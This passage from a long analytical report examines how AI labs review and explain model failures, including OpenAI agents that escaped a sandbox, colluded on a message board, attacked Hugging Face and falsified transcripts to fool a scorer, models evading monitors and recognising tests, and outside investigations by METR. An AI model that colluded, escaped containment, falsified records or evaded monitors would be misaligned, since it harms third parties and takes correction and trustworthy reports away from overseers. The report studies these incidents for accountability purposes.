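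A blameless account would include what Anthropic asked for, what Irregular thought Anthropic had asked for, who wrote the prompts that ruled out internet access, and whether either company tested the connection before the first run. Irregular could also check the draft and have any disagreement appended, as countries can with aviation reports. In September, Anthropic widened its account to cover the model's conduct and the company's decision to drop some alignment training.

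Companies have blamed users for chatbot failures since at least 2016, when Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter. Within a day Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users, but also accepted responsibility for not foreseeing it. Hostile users were a real cause, but they were predictable on Twitter, so the more useful question was why Microsoft had exposed an untried chatbot to so many of them at once.

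Musk gave a similar explanation in July 2025, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without such prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified" in a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

In January 2026, users were getting Grok to produce sexualized images of real people, including minors. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X responded by warning users of suspensions and legal consequences. Later that month, according to the German broadcaster DW, X blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. People who deliberately create illegal images deserve blame, and a just culture doesn't protect them. But X could also change what Grok would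 produce, and it didn't mention that in its first response.

Blaming the model is different because a model can't be afraid of losing its job. Claude was carrying out an exercise that people had assigned to it, but SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* uses the word "rogue", which suggests a machine slipping out of control. An engineer learns even less from "rogue" than from "misaligned". Still, penalizing a model is partly like frightening an employee. If a lab penalizes a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave such things out, and investigators lose some of their best evidence.

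A model's output can also contain blame. After the May incident, Grok generated a reply to a user saying that "some rogue employee" had changed its prompt. xAI's statement hadn't used the word "rogue", and Grok had no evident access to information about who made the change or why. A postmortem should not treat such a reply as evidence of what happened.

### How often companies explain themselves at all

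Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for wider patterns in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. Their March 2025 copy held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The database's editors had marked 163 of those reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from the companies responsible. The researchers read these and found that only five (3%) were official statements that a company had volunteered. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, lawmakers and others, or remarks requested by journalists or regulators.

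In those remarks, companies often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer pointed out that customers could adjust it.

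The statements that companies volunteered weren't much more useful. They included Microsoft's post about Tay, a report on a security robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping center, and Google's statement on Gemini's historical images. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to learn but didn't say what they had learned or would do differently. That is slightly harsh on Google, which later published two plausible causes.

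Incidents in which the same company had built and run the system made up about 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a marked response, even though such a company could hardly deny responsibility. Who suffered the harm may matter more. Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month when it had harmed another organization, but wrote only a blog post about Tay. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and it rests on very few cases.

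The percentages may not hold for AI failures in general, because the database relies on mostly English-language news and a few very active contributors. The data also predate OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update and Anthropic's reports, so they can't show whether companies have improved since. They do suggest that the standard was very low before those reports.

### Does blamelessness protect executives?

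The main objection to blameless reviews is that they may protect the wrong people. A report that attributes a failure to "the release process" shields an executive who cut testing to meet a launch date as well as an engineer who mistyped a setting, even though the executive has much more power over the company. If the executive had heard about the risk and accepted it to save time, the usual assumption that people acted reasonably might be false.

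xAI's July account shows how this can happen. The Decoder summarizes a New York Times investigation that put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. In June, after a user complained that an answer was too progressive, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July the prompt called for "politically incorrect" answers. This doesn't prove that Musk's intervention caused the Nazi posts, but an inquiry should have examined it. An explanation based only on old code blamed no employee and also left out the company's most powerful decision-maker.

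One reply is that just culture has never protected recklessness. The Friday Deploy gives the example of someone who bypasses three warnings before running a destructive command. That looks like bad judgment, unless every example in the documentation includes the option that skips the warnings. The essay also suggests checking whether one person makes repeated mistakes, which points to a problem with that person, or many people make the same mistake, which points to a problem with the system.

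The second half of that rule is sound, but the first half needs care. Suppose one release in 200 causes an outage. An engineer who makes 400 releases a year will cause about two outages a year, while an equally careful colleague who makes 20 will cause about one every ten years.

A rule about recklessness also depends on who applies it. Executives usually decide what counts as reckless in their own company, which is the problem Dekker identified. A board or an outside body would be better placed to judge the executives. It should do so separately from the postmortem, as aviation separates safety investigations from prosecutions.

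An account can also describe decisions and roles without naming people. The Lion Air report discussed what the captain and first officer did, and readers could learn from it without knowing their names. A lab can likewise write that the head of product approved a launch, and give the date and the evidence available at the time. Readers will often be able to work out who that was, which is reasonable to accept for someone in a senior job, because hiding the role would also hide the decision.

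J. Paul Reed, an engineer who has written about incident reviews, would replace "blameless" with "blame-aware". Reed argues that people instinctively look for someone to blame, so a review should admit this and watch for it. For example, a facilitator might ask everyone at the start whom they privately hold responsible and what evidence would change their minds. This seems useful, especially when people privately blame an executive and don't want to say so, though it won't help much if that executive is in the room.

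### Applying the line to a launch

OpenAI's launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is a good test of these replies, since the company later called it "the wrong call". On the published facts, the launch doesn't look reckless. The measurements favored the update, the testers' doubts were vague, and no rule made such doubts a reason to wait. By Reason's substitution test, another manager with the same results might well have launched too. If testers expressed vague doubts about nearly every model, managers would also have learned to discount them.

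One missing fact could change this judgment, which is whether the person who approved the launch knew about the staff chat channel on sycophancy. An account that named roles and decisions might read:

> The [role] approved the launch on [date]. Results from the standard tests and the A/B test were favorable. Some testers had said the model felt off. The [role] [knew/did not know] that other staff were discussing sycophancy. No rule required a delay.

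If that person did know, the report should explain why the discussion didn't change the decision. The explanation might still be reasonable, but "too little weight on testers' impressions" would no longer adequately describe what happened.

OpenAI's later decision to keep the March version, although it was sycophantic too, is harder to excuse as a lack of information because it was a deliberate tradeoff. The decision may have been defensible, because an older version would have been worse at other things users needed. But readers can judge it only if the company says who made the decision, how much harm they expected and what alternatives they considered.

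The standard for people's decisions also rises after their company has learned from a failure. OpenAI has now promised to let behavior problems block a launch, so a manager who overrode clear evidence of sycophancy would be knowingly breaking the company's rule, and a blameless report would have to include this.

### Whether staff are safe to speak

Outsiders know little about how AI labs review failures internally. The labs' published reports leave out how many internal reviews took place, who asked for them, and what happened afterwards to the people involved. The available evidence is fragmentary, and most of it has more than one explanation.

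The OpenAI testers who voiced doubts about GPT-4o evidently weren't too afraid to speak. The employees who later talked to the New York Times may have found the internal channels inadequate, or they may just have answered when reporters called. In 2026, one OpenAI team's observations of the agents' message board never reached the leaders of the July response. The team may have been afraid to report them, or it may have had no obvious person to tell.

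Babuschkin's posts are more direct evidence because they show how an xAI cofounder publicly reacted to a mistake. Other employees could see that he had responded to a colleague's error by criticizing the colleague's background. He also wrote, "We love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes", which may have softened the effect. Neither post shows how xAI treated the employee in private.

For the same reason, a neutral public report is weak evidence. Suppose an engineer at one lab gets a setting wrong and reports it within minutes, and colleagues thank them. An engineer at another lab makes the same mistake, hides it for a week and is fired when a manager finds out. Both labs could publish the same sentence: "A configuration change caused the model to give incorrect answers." Lawyers and press officers have their own reasons to remove names, and a report without names can protect a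 company as well as its staff.

Better evidence would come from what employees report voluntarily. A lab could publish how many reviews began with someone reporting their own mistake, how many concerned near misses, and how long people waited before speaking up. As in aviation, more reports wouldn't by themselves mean more mistakes. An outside organization could also ask staff, in an anonymous survey, what happened to the last colleague who reported an error.

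## Turning findings into changes and checking that they work

When a nurse gives the wrong drug because two vials look alike, the hospital can remind staff to read labels, or it can stop buying one of the vials. Hospitals compare such remedies on a scale called the action hierarchy. The scale is part of RCA2, a method of root cause analysis described in IHI's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool*, the patient safety center of the US Department of Veterans Affairs did the original work on the categories.

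### From reminders to redesign

Weaker actions rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The examples in CMPA's *Action Hierarchy Tool* include caution labels, training on hard-to-use equipment, and having a second person check a dose calculation. Intermediate actions help people remember and pay attention, for instance by having staff read critical lab results back aloud. Stronger actions change the equipment or the process so that the mistake is hard to make. Examples from the Syndicate of Hospitals in Lebanon include engineering controls, standardized equipment, removing unnecessary steps, and "tangible involvement by leadership", which means buying the equipment and providing enough staff.

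The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* call for hospitals to take at least one stronger or intermediate action per root cause, with weaker ones as a stopgap. The Minnesota Department of Health warns that weaker actions used alone are unlikely to produce lasting improvement.

Hospitals often choose them anyway. In *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2*, researchers rated 148 corrective actions that followed 67 safety events:

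| Strength | Share of actions | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56.8% | 97.6% |
| Intermediate | 24.3% | 80.6% |
| Strong | 10.1% | 73.3% |

(The remaining 8.8% lacked enough information to rate.) That works out to about 11 completed strong actions for 67 events. A memo takes an afternoon, while a redesign needs money and other departments' cooperation. An organization that measures progress only by counting closed action items, a measure Google's teams partly rely on, can therefore score well by choosing easy ones.

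AI labs have no agreed version of the scale. A reasonable adaptation is to ask how far a remedy depends on the model obeying, or on staff acting at the right moment:

| Remedy | Likely place | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Weaker | The model following the instruction, and nobody removing it |
| New evaluation | Weaker on its own | Someone acting on a bad score |
| Launch veto | Intermediate | Managers using it when a delay is expensive |
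| Changed rewards | Intermediate, or stronger if retraining confirms the effect | The lab having found the right reward |
| Isolated test systems | Stronger | The isolation having no holes |

A lab can add a weak remedy in minutes, and it can still have a large effect, as some of the warnings in the Mythos 5 reruns did. But the effect can fade within a few turns.

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested. They got out through the package store, which OpenAI had connected to the sandbox so models could install software. Loading the packages in advance and cutting that connection would remove a step, a kind of change that hospitals rank highly.

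### What became of the May 2025 promises

ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025) recommends that hospitals hold a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final review meeting, then conduct audits to confirm that the change has lasted 12 to 18 months. OpenAI promised six changes after the sycophantic GPT-4o update but doesn't appear to have published any such follow-up, so outsiders have to infer the results from later launches.

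The promise to test for sycophancy before launch is the easiest to confirm. OpenAI published the results in August 2025 in the GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's safety tests. The main GPT-5 model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones. Publishing these results went beyond OpenAI's promise, which was only to run the tests.

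A year later, the figure is harder to track. The chapters on the model's behavior in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for hallucinations, deception and mental health, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test or report it under another heading, but without a comparable number for each model, readers can't tell whether the improvement lasted.

OpenAI also promised that "in some cases" it would run an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model before launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention one, though skipping it wouldn't break the promise. An action item that met Google's standard would have specified which kinds of update must go through the phase and how long it should last.

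The most important promise was to let bad behavior block a launch.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved in areas such as laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on both. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) adds that it went beyond its task without checking back for further directions.

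This is good evidence that a model's behavior can now stop a launch at OpenAI. Deception was on the list of launch-blocking concerns the company drew up in May 2025. But the decision came almost 17 months after that promise and two months after the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That incident may have influenced the decision more than the promise did.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also an easier decision than the one OpenAI got wrong in 2025. Astra had measurably bad results, while the GPT-4o update tested well and only made a few testers uneasy. OpenAI has promised to block launches over "qualitative signals" too, but shelving Astra doesn't show whether it would do that.

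A model also still exists after a veto on its release. Since September, OpenAI has required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff use them. In the quoted remarks, Jain doesn't say whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed that evaluation or how far it fell short of the bar for release. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol evidently went on sale, since *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists its price.

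GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

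OpenAI shelved one model partly because of how the model reported its work, then released the next with a related fault and a prompt edit. That may be reasonable if the second fault was much milder, but readers would need both models' scores on the same test to judge. Customers who run the model outside Codex with a different prompt also wouldn't benefit from the edit.

### Promises after the hacking incidents

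OpenAI's plan of August 2026 contains more strong actions than its 2025 promises did. The company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, began building more isolated sandboxes, and required monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or evaluations. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the plan. In its safety overview a week later, OpenAI reported stricter isolation, encrypted model checkpoints and monitoring of full transcripts for Astra. This shows that OpenAI acted quickly, but listing the safeguards it installed doesn't test whether they work.

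One commitment is specific enough for outsiders to check if OpenAI publishes the data. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, they took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. The new rule would also require on-call staff to stop a run they didn't understand if the system had graded the alert as severe, whereas in June they could let such a run continue. OpenAI could report how many of these alerts it receives, how long responders take and how often they pause a run.

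Another part of the plan concerns impossible tasks. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident. Per task, that is a large difference:

$$\frac{93/198}{7/700} \approx 47$$

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Removing tasks that nobody can show to be solvable would be simpler and work even if the new rewards didn't. OpenAI didn't say in its August summary whether it has removed such tasks.

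Anthropic also combined several kinds of remedy. It hardened its test environments, set requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking, and added a pre-release test with no permitted solution. It then tested its defenses on the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. Claude Fable 5's safeguards against hacking would have blocked all three incidents, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two.

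Anthropic also reported the monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident, which is more useful to other labs than another success. But Anthropic already knew the details of these incidents, as OpenAI did in the retrospective test of its own monitoring.

### Why a fix can miss

A fix may remove the signs of a problem without solving it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's overview also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. Suppose each model misbehaves in 100 tasks, and the monitor catches 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would then receive half as many flags even though it misbehaves as often as Sol.

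This probably isn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI also found Astra better at respecting boundaries in other tests. The company could check by planting the same misbehavior in both models' transcripts, leaving the reasoning in each model's own style, and measuring what share the monitor catches for each model.

The same faulty reward or data may also have gone into models that are already in training. This is how the goblin problem returned in GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had dealt with it in GPT-5.4. Drug companies record batch numbers so that they can recall every package from a contaminated batch. A lab would similarly need a record of each model and dataset that used a particular reward, and an action item for every one still in use.

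Tests can also fit the last incident too closely. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes a test that tempts the model to cheat on difficult ExploitGym problems, and another for unintended communication between agents. Both resemble what went wrong in July. Labs should run such tests because old faults do come back, but a pass mostly shows that the lab has dealt with that incident. Anthropic acknowledges that before its own incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution, and that it probably has other gaps.

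*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts on mundane tasks. The objection is sound for rare failures. If a model did something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 54,000 tasks would have a 58% chance of missing it (0.99999⁵⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.58). But 54,000 ordinary tasks are a very good test for common faults, such as skipping a step without mentioning it, because nobody wrote the tasks to resemble an incident.

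### Checking a fix on fresh cases

Suppose a lab wants to reduce flattery and has a collection of bad conversations to work from. Before the work starts, someone outside the team should write new cases with the same fault but different subjects and wording. That person should also write opposite cases, where the user is right and the model ought to agree. The team decides in advance what result would count as success, then runs the old and new models on everything. With 200 runs in each cell, the (invented) failure rates might be:

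| Cases | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations used to design the fix | 40% | 2% |
| Fresh cases of flattery | 38% | 25% |
| User is right, model wrongly disagrees | 5% | 18% |

The fix removed about a third of the failures on fresh cases, although the first row alone would suggest that it nearly solved the problem. The 13-point drop is nearly three times the standard error of about 4.6, so it is unlikely to be luck. The last row shows a new fault. The model has partly learned to contradict people, which lowers its flattery score without making it better at judging who is right.

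Cases are no longer fresh once engineers have seen the results and adjusted the model. They then belong in the first row, so the lab needs to keep other cases in reserve and use them only before a launch. It also needs to rerun older models whenever it changes a test. Otherwise, it can't tell a better model from an easier test. OpenAI (2026) did this on 22 September, when it revised some of its alignment evaluations and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions.

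Agents make checking harder because they may behave differently when a task looks like a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when it was being evaluated. The lab should therefore also measure the behavior in real use, before and after the fix. An audit like ASHRM's would continue for 12 to 18 months. The lab will probably have replaced the model by then, so it has to keep measuring the same behavior in each successor.

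### Whether reviews help at all

The best evidence comes from debriefs, in which people discuss a task they have just done. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations compared with controls. If performance follows a bell curve, the average team with a debrief would do better than about 75% of teams without one. The researchers describe this as an improvement of roughly 25%, but that doesn't mean 25% fewer errors. Keiser and Arthur (2021) did a larger meta-analysis of after-action reviews, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals across 61 studies, and found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

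These are large effects, and many of the studies had control groups. But in a typical debrief, the people who did a task review it and then do something similar again. After a model failure, one group writes the review, other groups have to make the changes, and the next model may be quite different. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also defined debriefs as developmental rather than punitive, so their result can't show how much blamelessness itself contributes.

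Hospital root cause analysis is a closer match, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Martin-Delgado and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies and found only two that could establish, to some extent, that the analyses had made patients safer. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 analyses done over eight years at one academic medical institution. Several types of event kept recurring despite repeated analyses, and the most common remedy was training. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether more harm would have occurred without the analyses. Perhaps the investigators found the right causes but the hospital chose remedies too weak to address them.

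Aviation's safety record, which supporters of blameless reporting often cite, can't show how much the reports contributed. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimate that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. NASA's confidential reporting system started during the first of those periods, but over the same decades airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators, and instruments that warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft. There was no similar industry without confidential reporting to compare them with.

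Individual cases do show how a report could save lives. In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

Google's 2016 book credits the company's postmortem culture with fewer outages but gives no comparison to support this. Google could check its archive to see whether teams that finish their action items have fewer repeat outages. But well-run teams might finish more action items and also have fewer repeat outages without one causing the other, so an experiment would be more convincing. Google could take a few hundred overdue action items, give a random half of them extra engineering time, and count how many of the original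 failures recur in each half.

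## Bringing in outside investigators

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mostly investigated their models' failures themselves, and each chose which evidence to publish. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate such incidents. The next day, OpenAI let three independent researchers investigate.

### METR's proposal

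The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a plan for companies to log incidents in which an agent clearly acted against people's intentions, then investigate the most serious ones more deeply. Independent researchers would ideally lead these deeper investigations, or at least review them in depth.

Some of METR's questions are about conduct, such as which models were involved, which safeguards were on, and how the agent's reasoning changed along the way. METR also asks whether the agent tried to deceive people or work with other copies of itself, and whether it would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. Other questions are about root causes, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the company's planned fixes would address that.

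To answer them, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training;
- for the most thorough inquiries, retrain a model without part of its data.

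This much access is a lot to ask of a company, but one kind can't easily replace another. Transcripts record what an agent did, but not whether its training had rewarded similar conduct. Staff can explain why nobody stopped a test, which investigators couldn't learn from experiments on the model.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner, like ICAO's preliminary reports. A company would also need a rule for which incidents are serious enough for an outside investigation. It could use the severity tiers in METR's catalogue of agent incidents, but if it does the scoring itself, it still decides which failures outsiders see.

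### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry at OpenAI was much smaller than the one METR had proposed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they did it.

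1. **Terms.** OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators had seven questions to answer, about matters such as the order of events, how the agents collaborated and why they joined in.
2. **First visit, 29 to 31 July.** The original plan was for this to be the only one.
3. **Second visit, 5 and 6 August.** The investigators had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and wanted to run more experiments.
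4. **Third visit, 15 and 16 August.** Their second draft had noted gaps in the data, so OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts.
5. **Review and publication.** OpenAI proposed redactions and other edits, and the report came out on 26 August.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. Most of the evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Three people reading transcripts ten hours a day for six days would have about eight minutes for each one. The transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

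The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the agents in the incident had run on. In one case, an AI reader summarized a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second AI reader then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators saw no sign that either reader was lying, but an overly generous reading can also distort a finding.

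Investigators can measure this kind of error by reading a random sample themselves. If they read 100 transcripts and agree with the AI reader every time, they can be 95% confident that it misreads no more than about 3% of all the transcripts, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Reading 100 very long transcripts carefully is feasible in an eight-week inquiry but hard in six days. A second AI reader from another company would also help, because it would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the first.

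### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. In their reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help the group. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records in places, all on a small scale.

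OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke in to steal the answers to a test, but the outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. If the investigators are right, hiding the answers better would leave much of the problem unsolved.

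In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' stated reason for altering transcripts was always to fool the scorer. Some accounts of the findings go further than the evidence. For example, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) says that the agents hid their behavior from OpenAI's human workers.

These conclusions about motive rest largely on the agents' written reasoning. One of the best ways to check them would have been to resample the main model in the incident, as Anthropic later did with Mythos 5. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had encrypted the model and restricted access even for its own researchers. Those measures kept a dangerous model contained, but a lab could instead let investigators run such a model on an isolated machine.

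### Compared with an NTSB investigation

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agency decides, and can examine the airline, manufacturer and regulator | OpenAI set the dates, and the inquiry covered seven questions |
| Custody of evidence | The agency takes custody and controls the testing | OpenAI kept the originals and supplied copies, which lacked a small fraction of the activity |
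| Power to compel | Subpoenas, and a legal duty on operators to preserve evidence | None |
| Editorial control | Companies may comment, but the agency decides what to publish | The investigators wrote the report; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Findings about the organization | Can cover design, training and management | OpenAI's investigation process and planned repairs were out of scope |

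The main difference arises when a company doesn't want to help. OpenAI cooperated and provided more data when the investigators identified gaps, but it could have stopped after the first two days.

The investigators disclosed a good deal about the editing. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators marked the paraphrases that replaced the others. A statement at the front says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can therefore see where most of the important cuts are, but not where OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone changed the text.

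The last row of the table matters most for a blameless postmortem. An outside investigator could have asked the staff who saw the message board in May and June what they knew, whom they told and what they expected to happen next. Only OpenAI has investigated these decisions, and its account does not answer most of those questions.

The two reports also corroborate each other less than readers might assume. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job.

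### Could a harsher report backfire?

Critics objected that the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. Those questions didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior had arisen in training, or what else the agents might have done. METR's own proposal had called for answers to questions like these. Some critics also refused to call the inquiry independent, since OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time.

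The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, write in a footnote that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This concern affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The argument for blameless reviews is that engineers hide mistakes when they fear blame. It applies only partly to companies facing outside investigators, because a law can require a company to preserve its records and hand them over, while nobody can force an engineer to volunteer a mistake that only the engineer knows about. Outside inquiries also give a company good publicity, so it has some reason to accept terms it dislikes.

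The critics are right about the inquiry's limits, but they don't show that it was worthless. Without it, the public would have only OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. A company could reduce the pressure on investigators by agreeing in advance which incidents they may examine and what they may publish. METR would then have less reason to worry about losing access to the next incident if it wrote a critical report.

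### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced better terms on 9 September for an inquiry into the four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems. The agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

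Preparing for the inquiry was itself useful, because it exposed the fourth incident. If the eight weeks started on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. As of early December, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings. On 23 November, METR's *Updates* page had no report on the Claude incidents, but it also omitted the August report on OpenAI, so it isn't a complete record. The parties may have extended the agreement, which would fit METR's estimate that a full investigation could take months.

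METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime, under terms that vary by document. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The November review shows that METR can publish a disagreement with a company that gives it access, although neither document is an incident investigation.

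Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a more lasting arrangement, in which a METR team has access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Evaluators already inside a company could start asking questions on the day of an incident, before memories fade or repairs destroy evidence.

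SE Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also says METR has too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

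More staff and stricter rules on conflicts of interest could address the first two objections. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to hire. The third objection is harder to address because a company that gives up its veto over what METR writes can still end METR's access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

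Paying for this work raises a similar problem. In September, Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. An industry-wide levy would be one way to keep a company from choosing and paying its own investigators.

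### Investigating without permission

Outsiders can sometimes study agents without asking a company. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects reports of agent activity on the public internet. In a post from October 2026, a volunteer links several models, including Grok 4.5, to attempts to get around websites' restrictions during benchmark runs. The post does not establish that any of the attempts succeeded. Another post describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers, but the model and its operator are unknown.

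Outsiders can expose incidents that a company missed or kept quiet, but they can seldom explain them because they can't see the agent's prompt, reasoning or training.

### A standing investigation board

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed a federal board modeled on the NTSB. They argue, Common Dreams reports, that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's conduct. The board could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR. Clear triggers would determine when it could open an investigation. The law would protect some confidential information, and a single agency would take priority so that companies didn't face several inquiries at once.

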